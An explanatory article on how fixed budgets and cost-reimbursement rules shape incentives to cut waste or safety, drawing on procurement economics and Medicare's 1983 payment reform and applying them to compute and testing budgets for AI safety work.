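# Fixed safety and compute budgets without cost reimbursement: the incentives they create

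## What is a fixed budget without cost reimbursement?

Under a fixed budget without cost reimbursement, one party gives another a set amount of money or computing time for a piece of work, and the amount stays the same even if the work takes more or less than expected. Some public insurers pay hospitals a set amount per case, and governments buy some spacecraft at a fixed price. An AI company may give its safety researchers a set allowance of computing time, or pay an outside organisation a set fee to test a model.

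The alternative is cost reimbursement, under which the payer covers some or all of the recipient's actual costs. The choice between them determines who gains when the recipient spends less. A recipient with a fixed sum has a reason to look for savings. Some savings will come from cutting waste, but others may come from cutting hours of testing, which might become apparent only after an accident, if at all.

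### The payment rule

Economists write most such arrangements in one line, which Barbosa (2009), in *Free-Riding in Procurement Design*, gives in its usual form:

T = b + aC

Here T is the payer's total payment, b is a fixed sum, C is the actual cost, and a is the reimbursement share, the fraction of each extra dollar of cost that the payer covers. The contract is fixed-price when a = 0 and "cost-plus" when a = 1, in which case the payer bears every dollar of cost. Contracts with a between 0 and 1 are called incentive contracts.

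Suppose both sides expect a job to cost 100 (in thousands of dollars) and choose b so that the payer pays exactly 100 if they are right. Then b is 100 when a = 0, 50 when a = 0.5, and 0 when a = 1. Now suppose the job actually costs either 130 or 80.

| Reimbursement share (a) | Fixed sum (b) | Actual cost (C) | Payer hands over (T) | Recipient's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 100 | −30 |
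| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 130 | 115 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| 1 | 0 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The recipient keeps a fraction 1 − a of every dollar it saves and pays the same fraction of every dollar it overspends. The *residual claimant* is the party that keeps any money left over and pays for any overrun. The recipient is the residual claimant when a = 0, and the payer is when a = 1. When a = 0.5, they share the role equally.

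Real contracts usually add a profit. A flat profit of 10 would raise every figure in the last column by 10 but would not change the incentive. If the profit is a percentage of actual cost, however, *a* rises above 1 and the recipient earns more by spending more. The *FAR Overhaul*, the revised US federal purchasing rules, prohibits procurement officers from signing contracts with this kind of percentage profit.

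The same text makes fixed-price contracts the default. The government posted it on July 1, 2026, to carry out an executive order from that spring, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026). The head of an agency must now approve in writing most contracts of any other type worth $100 million or more at the Department of Defense, or $10 million or more at most civilian agencies. Research and development contracts are exempt, with good reason, because a fixed price requires someone who can estimate the cost beforehand. AI safety research probably resembles this exempt work more than it resembles routine purchases.

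Full reimbursement is also common despite its weak incentives. Barbosa cites studies in which cost-plus contracts made up 43 percent of private contracts in the US building industry and 24 percent in French public transport. One explanation in that literature is that cost-plus contracts are easier to renegotiate when something unforeseen turns up on site.

The rule takes b as given, but in practice the two sides bargain over it, which makes the effect of a hard to measure. Cross (1966), in *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts*, examined the claim of the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that each dollar moved from cost-plus to incentive and fixed-price contracts saved at least ten cents. Overruns were smaller under incentive and fixed-price contracts, but greater efficiency was only one of eight possible reasons Cross listed. Another was that contractors who must carry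 more risk hold out for a higher target cost at the start. If the recipient in the example negotiates the sum up to 120 and then spends 110, it comes in under budget but spends 10 more than the job was expected to need. For Air Force contracts above $1 million between 1959 and 1964, Cross put the net saving from incentive contracts at 3.5 percent of target cost, and for 1964 alone at minus 5 percent. These figures are old and noisy, but they suggest that a small overrun is not proof that the contractor saved money.

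### What the payer cannot see

The payment rule matters because the payer sees little. A payer who could see everything would simply tell the recipient what to do. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built their theory of regulation on this problem, and *Jean Tirole* (2014), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, sets out a simplified version. A firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is how expensive the job is for that firm and e is the effort its manager puts into reducing the cost. The payer observes only C, so it can't tell whether a bill of 100 came from an easy job done with little effort or a hard job done with a lot.

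Economists call e *hidden effort*. It depends directly on the reimbursement share, a. A manager whose firm bears the whole cost will keep looking for savings until the next dollar saved is worth less than the trouble of finding it. If the firm is fully reimbursed (a = 1), the manager has no reason to look for savings.

The other unknown, β, is *hidden information* because the firm knows it before signing and the payer does not. A firm that expects the job to cost 80 can claim it will cost 100 and, under a fixed price, keep the difference of 20. A fixed price is therefore not necessarily the best deal for the payer, even when quality is not a concern. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the payer does best by offering a pure fixed price only to the most efficient firm and partly reimbursing the others, accepting less effort to cut costs in exchange for smaller windfall profits.

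A payer may notice poor work and still be unable to act on it. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) explains, an action can be hard to describe in advance, and a court may be unable to verify afterwards what somebody did. For example, a client can check that a testing report arrived on time and covers the agreed list of tests, but would struggle to prove to a judge that the tester should have spent another week on one odd result. Such thoroughness is an *unverifiable quality*, a feature of the work that the payer cannot prove to a court or regulator and so cannot write into the payment rule. Under a fixed price, the recipient gains as much from a dollar saved by skipping that extra week as from a dollar saved on idle staff.

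### Fixed price, lapsing allowance, cap and floor

People use "fixed budget" for at least four arrangements, which create quite different incentives. To compare them, we can use the same figure of 100 in each.

If a recipient is paid a fixed price of 100 and keeps any savings, a cost of 80 leaves it 20 richer and a cost of 130 leaves it 30 poorer. This is the pure case of a = 0. The contractor carries "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs", according to the federal purchasing regulation (*16.202-1 Description*, 2026). The recipient therefore has an incentive to cut every cost it can without breaching the contract.

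An allowance whose unspent part lapses works differently. The recipient has 100 to spend by the end of the year and must return whatever is left. It gains nothing by spending only 80, and the payer may then give it less next time, so it has a strong incentive to spend the full 100. It still has a reason to avoid waste, because a dollar wasted on one experiment is not available for another. If the work costs 130, the recipient must ask for more or leave part of the work undone.

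A cap is an upper limit on what the payer will cover, and it can be combined with any reimbursement share. American cost-reimbursement contracts have one: under the *FAR Overhaul*, the contractor may exceed the ceiling only at its own risk, unless the contracting officer agrees. With full reimbursement up to 100, the recipient breaks even at a cost of 80 but loses 30 at a cost of 130. It has no incentive to save until its costs reach the ceiling, after which it bears every extra dollar itself. A contractor that expects to exceed the ceiling will therefore behave, from the first day, much like one with a fixed price. Under cost sharing, if the payer in the table's middle rows covered half of each extra dollar but refused to pay more than 110 in total, a cost of 130 would leave the recipient with a loss of 20 instead of 15.

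A lapsing allowance and a fully reimbursed cap can in theory cost the payer the same amount, 80 in the good case and 100 in the bad one, but the recipients have different interests in the spending. A contractor with a cap is doing a specified job for somebody else and gains little from extra spending in itself, whereas a department with an allowance usually wants what the money buys.

A floor is a minimum that the recipient must spend on a stated use. If the floor is 100, the recipient must spend 100 even when 80 would be enough, and if the work needs 130, the floor does not provide the other 30. A recipient that would rather spend less will aim for exactly 100 and be tempted to count loosely related spending towards it. The closest equivalent in American procurement is the "level-of-effort" contract for research, under which the government pays a fixed amount for a specified quantity of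 work over a stated period, based on effort rather than results. Contracting officers may use this form only when they have reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the result. That condition would be sensible for any floor, though it is hard to meet in a young field.

Relabelling, or classing one kind of spending as another to gain from a payment rule, can also occur without floors. Cross described defence firms with both cost-plus and fixed-price work that had reason to book their overheads to the cost-plus side, where the government would refund them. He thought officials could not stop this without managing the projects themselves.

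### Payers and recipients in AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers find those numbers by *training*, which means adjusting them repeatedly against examples or feedback. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer. Both need *compute*, the computing capacity of specialised chips, often measured in chip-hours. Testing a model and monitoring it for bad behaviour also need compute, so a budget can be set in chip-hours, and T, b and C can all stand for either chip-hours or dollars. While a chip is running a safety test, it can't be used for training or to serve customers.

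A government may buy a system or a safety study from a developer at a fixed price, in which case the developer keeps what it saves, like any other contractor. A government may also require a developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety without paying for it. This requirement is a floor with both a and b at zero, so the developer bears the full cost of complying.

A client, such as a developer or a public body, may hire an outside evaluator to test a model for dangerous abilities or conduct. If the fee is fixed, the evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so a quicker test leaves it more money. A non-profit evaluator has no owners to pay, but it can spend the savings on its next test. The client may also supply computing time or access to the model for a limited period. Whatever the evaluator doesn't use in that period is lost, so it can have a reason to use every chip-hour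 while economising on staff.

The remaining relation is between a company and its own safety team. The payer and recipient belong to the same firm, so when management gives the team 100 and the team spends 80, the other 20 stays in the company. The residual claimant is the firm as a whole, or strictly speaking its owners, since Fama and Jensen (1983) reserve the term for those who hold the rights to an organisation's net cash flows. They observe that most other people in an organisation work for fixed pay or for pay tied to some specific measure, as a salaried safety researcher does. A researcher who owns shares also has a small stake, but the savings of a single team will barely move the share price.

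Management accounting supports the same conclusion. *Specific Knowledge and Divisional Performance Measurement* (Jensen and Meckling, 2009) compares five ways headquarters can judge a division, including as a profit centre or a cost centre. According to *Decentralisation and Transfer Pricing*, a textbook chapter from CAUL OER Collective, supporting divisions such as maintenance are typically cost centres, responsible for what they spend but not for what the company earns. A safety team fits that description. But in Jensen and Meckling's theory, cost centres work best where headquarters has good information about, among other things, the quality of the product. Management can know exactly what safety research costs and still may have only a rough idea of what it is worth.

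Management therefore has the profit motive to cut costs, because it sets the allowance and the company keeps whatever management withholds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a chief executive's pay typically depends heavily on the share price. The team, by contrast, has a motive to spend all it receives and ask for more. It may still drop tests because it has run out of compute, but no one on the team profits from doing so. So the first places to look for the effect of the profit motive on safety inside an AI company are the size of the allowance and whether the team actually receives it.

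Fixed sums can lead to cost-cutting, risk shifting and under-provision of safety, in AI and elsewhere. Cost-cutting means the recipient tries to do the work for less, by removing either waste or care. Risk shifting means making someone else, such as the payer, the public or another provider, bear the harm from a bad outcome. Under-provision means spending less on safety than would be best once harm to everyone, including outsiders, is counted.

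## When does a fixed budget cut waste, and when does it cut safety?

Recipients of a fixed budget may cut waste or safety, depending on how much waste there is to cut and how much of the harm from skimping they bear themselves. Economists have studied this problem in regulated firms, ordinary employment, hospitals and prisons, and a small numerical model can combine most of their results.

Suppose a provider, such as a hospital or a company that tests software, does a job for a payer. The provider decides how much to spend on safety (s) and how much effort to put into finding waste (e). The payer sees the total bill but can't tell how much went to safety, so it reimburses the same share, a, of every cost. The fixed sum, b, has to be large enough for the provider to accept the job, but it doesn't affect either decision because the provider receives it regardless. The amounts are illustrative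 and in thousands of dollars.

### Effort to cut waste

The model of hidden effort described earlier comes from Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). Effort burdens the manager, through long hours and quarrels with suppliers for example, and each extra unit is harder than the last. In the version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents, a unit of effort cuts the bill by one dollar. The best level of effort for society is the point at which the manager would find the next unit exactly as burdensome as losing one dollar.

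Under a fixed price, the manager keeps every dollar saved, and so keeps cutting costs until saving another dollar would take a dollar's worth of trouble. If the payer takes back half of every dollar saved, the manager stops when the trouble reaches fifty cents, although further savings would still be worth making.

In the worked model, each unit of effort saves 10, and the total cost of effort is e²/2, which means that the next unit costs about e. The provider keeps 10(1 − a) of each 10 it saves, so it stops where

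e = 10(1 − a).

At a fixed price (a = 0), the provider exerts 10 units of effort and saves 100. The effort costs it 50, which leaves a net gain of 50. If the payer reimburses half of all costs (a = 0.5), effort falls to 5 and the net gain to 37.5. If it reimburses 70% (a = 0.7), effort falls to 3 and the net gain to 25.5. Under full reimbursement (a = 1), both are zero.

City transport in France offers some support for this. In *Incentive regulatory policies*, Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002) compared the contracts in use there with the best ones an imperfectly informed regulator could write, and found that cost-plus contracts did worse than any of these best contracts. In another paper on the same industry, they found that operators put more effort into reducing costs under fixed-price contracts than under cost-plus ones. In both papers, they estimated effort with an economic model because nobody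 can observe it directly.

A firm paid a fixed price can save money by doing worse work as well as by cutting waste. If it cut only waste, the main concern with a fixed price would be that it can overpay an efficient firm. The slides of Tirole's 2014 Nobel lecture list careful monitoring of quality first among the practical implications of strong cost incentives.

### Spending on safety

Safety spending usually has diminishing returns. In the worked model, spending s brings a benefit of 20√s, counting everyone it protects, including people who have no contract with the provider. The first 25 brings a benefit of 100, but it takes another 75 to bring the next 100. Each further dollar brings a benefit of 10/√s, which falls to one dollar at s = 100. The best amount to spend is therefore 100, which produces a benefit of 200 and a net gain of 100.

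At a fixed price, the provider will choose that amount only if it cares about everyone's benefit as much as its own money. Suppose it counts 30% of the benefit, because an accident would drive away some customers and trouble its staff but would mostly hurt other people. Spending s is then worth 6√s to the provider, and each further dollar is worth 3/√s. It stops spending when this equals one dollar, at s = 9. Each dollar between 9 and 100 would have produced more than a dollar of total benefit, but less than a dollar of benefit to the provider.

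Reimbursement makes safety cheaper for the provider. If the payer covers a share a, each dollar of safety costs the provider only 1 − a, so it stops where 3/√s = 1 − a. This gives

s = 9 / (1 − a)²,

or 36 at a = 0.5 and 100 at a = 0.7.

This half of the model follows Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*. They wrote while Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people over 65, was replacing cost reimbursement with a fixed payment for each hospital case. In their model, a doctor chooses how much hospital care to give and weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit. If the doctor gives the patient's benefit a weight w, and the payer reimburses a share a of the cost, the doctor continues until

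w × (benefit of the next unit of care) = (1 − a) × (cost of the next unit).

The best amount of care is where the next unit's benefit equals its cost. The doctor chooses that amount when the reimbursed share of costs, a, equals 1 − w. A fixed price sets a = 0, so it is right only when w = 1, meaning the doctor values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as a dollar of hospital profit. When w = 0.3, the right share is 0.7, as in the worked model. Ellis and McGuire thought w was most likely between 0 and 1, because doctors need access to hospitals and patients rarely shop around.

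### Combining the two decisions

Ellis and McGuire's simple case has a constant cost for each unit of care, so the hospital has no waste to cut. Adding effort, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, lets the hospital reduce its costs. Total net benefit is then the benefit of safety minus its cost, plus the savings from effort minus the cost of that effort. Payments from the payer to the provider cancel out because one side's loss is the other's gain.

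| Reimbursement share (a) | Safety spending (s) | Net benefit of safety | Cost-cutting effort (e) | Net benefit of cost-cutting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 51 | 10 | 50 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 84 | 5 | 37.5 | 121.5 |
| 0.65 | 73 | 98 | 3.5 | 29 | 127 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 25.5 | 125.5 |
| 0.8 | 225 | 75 | 2 | 18 | 93 |

The total net benefit peaks near 127, when the payer reimburses about 65% of costs. The peak is a little below 70% because safety spending is exactly right at 70%, and small departures from the right amount barely reduce its net benefit. Lowering the share from 70% to 65% cuts safety spending by 27 but its net benefit by only 2, and it raises the net benefit of cost-cutting by more than 3.

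If the payer could order both the best safety spending (s = 100) and the best effort (e = 10), the total would be 150. No value of a reaches 150, because the best effort requires a fixed price and the best safety spending requires a 70% share. A payer that could identify safety costs and reimburse them separately might recover some of the shortfall of 23.

The best reimbursement share also depends on how much waste there is. Suppose each unit of effort saves 20 instead of 10. The gain from full effort rises from 50 to 200, and the best share falls to about 13%. Safety spending is then only about 12, which is far too little, but raising it through general reimbursement would give up too many other savings. So a payer can be right to prefer something close to a fixed price even when that price clearly cuts safety, though it still has good reason to look for another way to protect safety, such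 as inspections.

### What full reimbursement gets wrong

The table also shows the total falling quickly once the share passes 0.7. At 0.8 the provider spends 225 on safety, more than twice the best amount, and the total is lower than under a fixed price. At 0.9 it would spend 900 for a benefit of 600. Most of that spending would reduce risk a little, so the provider could sincerely defend each item, but the money would have done more good elsewhere.

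With full reimbursement, safety costs the provider nothing, so the provider has no reason to stop while more spending brings any benefit. In the worked model, more spending always brings some benefit, so the provider never stops. Ellis and McGuire assume, more realistically, that more care eventually harms the patient, for example through infections caught in hospital. The doctor in their model therefore orders care until the next unit adds no benefit, even though that unit still costs money.

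Full reimbursement can also reward firms for creating waste. In *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, Bougheas and Worrall (2001) study a firm that can inflate its costs to raise its reimbursement. In their model, when auditing total costs is expensive, the best scheme pays low-cost firms a fixed price, so they don't pad, and tolerates some padding by high-cost firms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes a related problem when regulators let a monopoly raise its prices to cover its costs and limit only its rate of return. The firm then has no real reason to minimise costs and has a reason to overinvest in capital.

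Reimbursing part of the costs avoids the worst of these problems, but the payer has to know roughly how much the provider cares about safety. Suppose the payer believes the provider counts 30% of the benefit, so it reimburses 70% of costs, but the provider actually counts 50%. The provider would then spend about 278 on safety, and the total would be 81, compared with 125 under a plain fixed price. A payer that overestimates the provider's indifference can therefore do more damage by reimbursing too much than by reimbursing nothing.

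Ellis and McGuire propose estimating the weight by comparing how much providers reduce care when they start to bear its cost with how much fully informed patients would reduce it if they had to pay for it themselves. If providers cut twice as much as such patients would, the weight is about one half. In practice patients are rarely fully informed, and the method would be even harder to apply to safety, where many of the people at risk aren't customers.

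### Work that nobody measures

So far we have assumed that the provider's search for waste takes nothing away from safety. This assumption favours the fixed price, because the same people often look for waste and work on safety, and their time is limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of the results. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher has a reason to spend less time on those.

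If we leave aside the worker's fear of risk, their rule for the best reward is simple as long as the worker does some of each task:

reward for measured work = its value − the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

For example, suppose that an hour spent looking for savings is worth 100 but takes half an hour away from checking for faults. If an hour of checking is worth 150, the search loses 75 worth of checking, and the right reward is the remaining 25. In a procurement contract, the provider would then keep about a quarter of what it saves, which is a reimbursement share of about 0.75. If an hour of checking were worth more than 200, the employer would do best to discourage the search.

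Cutting costs and improving safety can also help each other. An engineer who simplifies a system to save money may also make it easier to test. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule, the reward for saving should then be stronger, because saving also improves safety.

They also prove a more extreme result. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. The builder can move hours freely between speed and care, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend every hour on speed, so the best contract contains no bonus. The job still gets done because the model assumes that people will willingly do some work without extra pay.

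Holmstrom and Milgrom call that contract a "fixed wage", which is different from a fixed price. A contractor on a fixed price keeps every dollar it saves. A builder on a fixed wage gains nothing from finishing cheaply, so when the measured task is saving money, a fixed wage is closer to full reimbursement. Their result is therefore an argument against fixed prices for work in which unmeasured care is essential.

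They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. A company could have one team look for savings and another test for faults. No one would then have to divide their attention between the two tasks, but under a fixed price the teams would still compete for the same money.

### Savings that do harm

Some savings damage quality directly. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses private prisons as its main example. A company that runs a prison for a set price can hire fewer or cheaper guards. The contract can't describe every such decision in advance, so the company can do this without breaching it.

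In their model, the contractor chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs, and each cut also lowers quality. The best level of effort for society is the point where the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the harm from lower quality, equals the cost of that effort. The contractor ignores the harm because it falls on others, and so cuts costs too far.

We can add this to the worked model by assuming that each unit of effort still saves 10 but also does 4 of harm to other people, which the provider ignores. The best effort is now 6 instead of 10. At a fixed price the provider still chooses 10, and the last 4 units reduce the net benefit of cost-cutting from 18 to 10. The best reimbursement share rises by only about 3 percentage points, because at a share of about 65% the provider was already making only 3.5 units of effort.

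Hart and colleagues assume that a cut never does more damage than it saves. They call this assumption important and mention untrained prison guards as a case where it could fail. It could easily fail for safety work too. Dropping a week of tests saves a week's wages, but if those tests would have found a dangerous fault, the resulting accident might cost thousands of times as much. Whether the cut is harmful on average depends on how likely the tests were to find such a fault.

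Their paper compares private contractors with public employees and excludes cost-sharing, so it doesn't show which reimbursement share a payer should choose. But it does show when strong cost incentives are useful. A contractor is better when cutting costs does little damage to quality. A public employee is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improving quality is unimportant or the employee has nearly as much incentive to improve it as the contractor.

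In this model, costs are always lower under the contractor, but quality can be lower or higher. A contractor that finds a way to make a prison safer can ask the government to pay more for it, and keeps half of the gain. A public employee also gets half if the government cannot replace him, but less if it can. The contractor's incentive to improve quality depends on a buyer who can recognise the improvement and is willing to renegotiate the price.

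The fixed sum must also stay fixed, because a provider that expects the payer to cover an overrun has less reason to cut anything, whether waste or safety. Hart and colleagues attribute public managers' weak incentives partly to how easily the government can replace them. A later reply, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, attributes the weak incentives instead to softer budgets, which result from the managers' lack of control over the assets.

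### When a fixed price leaves safety alone

The 30% in the worked model stands for everything that makes a provider care about harm to other people. The next table changes only that figure.

| Share of the benefit the provider counts | Safety spending at a fixed price | Total at a fixed price | Best reimbursement share | Total at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 69 | about 89% | 110 |
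| 30% | 9 | 101 | about 65% | 127 |
| 50% | 25 | 125 | about 42% | 139 |
| 80% | 64 | 146 | about 14% | 149 |
| 100% | 100 | 150 | 0% | 150 |

If providers count 100% of the benefit, the fixed price is the best rule and achieves the ideal total of 150. If they count 80%, it comes so close that a payer would probably not bother with anything more complicated. The case against fixed prices therefore depends on providers counting much less than the full benefit, and there are several reasons why they might count most of it.

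Customers may be able to judge quality for themselves. Hart and colleagues describe a market where they can, and where suppliers compete at every level of quality. A supplier that cuts quality there has to accept a lower price, so it bears the whole cost of the damage and makes the right decision. Hart and colleagues consider the assumption good for most products and plausible for education, but probably wrong for health care.

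Laffont and Tirole (1991) make a similar distinction for regulated monopolies in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*. Buyers can inspect a "search good" before they buy it, so a regulator can reward quality through sales. With an "experience good", buyers discover the quality only by using it. The regulator then can't learn anything about quality from current sales and has to use the reimbursement rule to encourage both quality and cost-cutting, as in the worked model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Laffont and Tirole's work on quality as one explanation for cost-plus contracts in procurement.

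Even well-informed customers pay mainly for their own safety. If a factory's neighbours or a software company's non-customers would suffer most of the harm, competition for customers will not bring the provider's share close to 100%.

When customers learn about quality later, reputation can discourage a provider from skimping, because it may lose future business. Ellis and McGuire doubted that this would protect hospital patients under fixed payments. Very sick patients have the most reason to search for a good hospital, and they are also the most expensive to treat. A hospital with an excellent reputation could therefore attract the patients on whom it loses money.

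Both of these protections weaken when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful provider has a serious accident once in 1,000 jobs and a careless one once in 200. After 50 jobs, about 95% of careful providers will have a clean record, but so will about 78% of careless ones. A customer would find it hard to tell them apart from their records.

Delay has a similar effect. If skimping now will cost the provider 100 in lost business ten years later, and the provider discounts the future at 10% a year, the loss counts as only 39 today. The manager who made the cut may also have left by then, and customers may be unable to connect an accident with a test the provider dropped years earlier.

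Liability depends less on customers, because a court can make a provider pay after a single accident. If courts always identified the responsible party and made it pay for all the harm, the provider would count 100% of the benefit. But a victim usually has to show what the provider did wrong, which is difficult when the missing care was unverifiable. Ellis and McGuire expected the threat of malpractice suits to prevent the worst negligence, but they thought careful, profit-minded hospitals could still reduce care below an acceptable level. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, which matters most for very large accidents.

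Professional conscience works before anyone gets hurt, even when the harm is rare or distant. Many doctors and engineers do careful work that nobody will check, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for. Some may even count more than 100% of the benefit when weighing it against their employer's money. In the worked model, a provider that counted 120% of the benefit would spend 144 on safety at a fixed price, which is too much.

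A safety team inside an AI company may be closer to this case than to the 30% provider, since its members often care about the result and don't profit from skimping. If anyone gives little weight to other people's safety, it is more likely to be the managers who set the team's budget.

However, a fixed payment may weaken an outside provider's conscience. Ellis and McGuire point out that hospitals compete for doctors, and that under a fixed payment the doctors who order less care are the most profitable. They expected established habits and patients' expectations to limit the cuts at first. Over time, they thought hospitals would favour doctors who care more about profit, and inadequate care would become a real possibility.

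## What happened when hospitals were paid fixed sums?

Medicare was already testing that prediction on a national scale. *Medicare short-stay hospital services by diagnosis-related groups* (Latta and Helbing) reports that Congress ordered the switch from reimbursement to a fixed payment per case in 1983, and that it took effect for most short-stay hospitals on October 1 of that year. The reimbursement share in the payment rule fell from about 1 to about 0.

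Economists have probably studied this change more closely than any other switch from reimbursement to fixed prices. Researchers can match Medicare's records of hospital stays to dates of death, and compare patients who had the same illness before and after the change. But they lack a clean comparison group, because nearly the whole country changed at about the same time.

### A price for each diagnosis

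Hospital staff assign each patient to one of several hundred *diagnosis-related groups*, such as heart failure or hip fracture. Each group has a weight that reflects how much its patients usually cost, and the hospital receives

payment = base rate × weight of the group.

The base rate varies with local wages and a few other things, such as whether the hospital trains doctors. The weights have ranged from 0.09 for an allergic reaction to 22.8 for a liver transplant (Dafny, 2003, *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*). At the 2001 base rate for urban hospitals, $4,376, a hospital would receive about $400 for the allergic reaction and $100,000 for the transplant.

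The hospital keeps any surplus and bears any loss, although Medicare pays extra for exceptionally costly cases. Medicare updates the payment weights for each type of case every year, using the charges of all hospitals. One hospital's savings on hip fractures therefore hardly affect its own price, but if every hospital makes the same savings, the price for hip fractures will fall relative to other prices. Medicare doesn't need to know how cheaply any particular hospital could do the work, which removes much of the hidden-information problem, but it still can't easily see how sick each patient is.

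### Shorter stays

The research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the largest study of what happened to patients. The team collected the records of 16,758 Medicare patients from 300 hospitals in five states (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006, *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care*). Half of the patients had entered hospital in 1981 or 1982 and half in 1985 or 1986. All had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke. The team adjusted its results for how sick the patients were on arrival, in case hospitals had begun to admit a different mix of people.

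*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) reported outcomes for 14,012 patients. The average stay fell by 24%. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% of patients to 12.6%, but this makes the new payment system look better than it was, because patients who leave sooner are more likely to die somewhere else. Adjusted for sickness, the share of patients who died within 180 days of admission, in hospital or elsewhere, barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

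Ellis and McGuire's model predicts that fully reimbursed hospitals will provide some care of very little benefit. If hospitals had been doing this, we should expect a large cut in hospital days to bring no visible change in deaths, because hospitals would naturally cut the least useful days first.

However, the share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, and the number who went home in that state rose by 43%. Among patients who were unstable when they left, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of the others. In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) concluded from trends over time and comparisons between groups of patients and hospitals that the new payment system had not affected deaths but had made patients more likely to go home unstable.

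The study could still have missed some deaths. Suppose leaving too early caused the whole difference between the 16% and 10% death rates, which is unlikely because the unstable patients were presumably sicker to begin with. Three more unstable patients in every 100 would then mean about 2 extra deaths per 1,000. With roughly 7,000 patients in each period, chance alone could move the 180-day death rate by about 15 per 1,000 in either direction. The result rules out a large increase in deaths but not a small one, which would add up over millions of patients.

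Medical care was also improving for other reasons. Draper and colleagues found that treatment of heart attack, stroke and heart failure was better after the payment change, and that treatment of the other two conditions did not differ significantly, but the improvement had started before 1983. A stable death rate is less reassuring if deaths would otherwise have fallen. Rogers and colleagues' analysis of trends is the main reason to doubt that the payment change prevented such a fall.

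### Costs that moved elsewhere

Patients who leave hospital early often still need care. Neu and Harrison (1988), in *Posthospital Care Before and After the Medicare Prospective Payment System*, linked Medicare's bills for hospital stays to its bills for nursing and home care afterwards. Their results suggested that this care was replacing the last few days in hospital. The hospital saved the full cost of those days, while Medicare paid separately for some of the replacement care and families provided some of it. Part of the saving was real, because a day in a nursing home usually costs less than a day in hospital, but the hospital's accounts would overstate it.

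When Medicare held down their payments, hospitals also shifted costs to private insurers. A 1998 study by the economist David Cutler, which Dafny describes, found that they did this between 1985 and 1990, but cut capacity and nursing staff instead between 1990 and 1995. Shifting costs may have been easier than cutting them while private insurers would still pay. If so, studies of the first few years would understate how much hospitals eventually cut.

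### The size of the payment

In the worked model, the fixed sum b has no effect on safety as long as the provider accepts the job, but real hospitals seem to behave differently. Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, separated two changes that both took effect in 1983. Every hospital lost reimbursement for extra treatment, but the average payment rose for some hospitals and fell for others. According to a 2006 summary of the paper by the blog Healthcare Economist, he used Medicare and Social Security records from 1981 to 1988, with Massachusetts as a comparison because it joined the system later.

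At hospitals whose average payment fell, a greater share of deaths occurred during the stay or soon after discharge, but the difference had disappeared a year later. Apparently, some patients who would have died within the year died sooner. RAND could easily have missed such an effect, because its averages combined hospitals that gained from the new prices with hospitals that lost.

Dafny doubts Cutler's estimates because payments fell most at hospitals with high costs, which may have had more waste to cut. The price change and the response to it could therefore share a cause. But she also cites research in which hospitals with higher average payments kept patients longer or had better survival. If a hospital spends its surplus on care, as many non-profit hospitals do, a smaller payment reduces the care it can provide even when the reimbursement share hasn't changed.

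Cutler also found that readmissions rose after the change. He attributed this to accounting rather than worse health. A hospital paid per stay earns more if it treats one illness in two stays. RAND found no change in readmissions for its five conditions, so the evidence that poor care led to readmissions is weak.

### Upcoding

A hospital can raise its income without changing anyone's treatment by recording its patients as sicker than they are. This is *upcoding*, the medical form of relabelling. Dafny measured it by studying a 1988 change to the diagnosis groups.

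Before then, 95 diagnoses had two payment groups each. The better-paid group was for patients who had complications or were over 69, and the other was for everyone else. Officials discovered that age alone added only about 4% to hospital charges, while complications added about 30%. They removed age from the definitions and recalculated the weights. On average, the weight of the better-paid group rose by 11.3% and the weight of the other fell by 6.2%.

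For one common heart-rhythm disorder, the new payment weights were 0.8535 with complications and 0.5912 without. At a base rate of $4,376, recording a complication raised the hospital's payment by about $1,150.

Hospitals recorded more complications, especially in the diagnoses where the gap between the two prices had widened most. Dafny estimated that this brought them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded more strongly. Until 1987, the share of patients under 70 with recorded complications followed the same trend at every type of hospital. By 1991 it had risen by about 18 percentage points at for-profit hospitals and about 13 points at the others. A former manager at the largest for-profit chain said the chain rewarded managers for moving patients into the better-paid groups.

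When the price of a diagnosis rose, hospitals generally did not admit more patients with it or treat them more intensively, although they may have spent somewhat more on planned admissions. They spent the extra money on care for all their patients. The direct harm from upcoding therefore fell on Medicare, which paid more for the same work.

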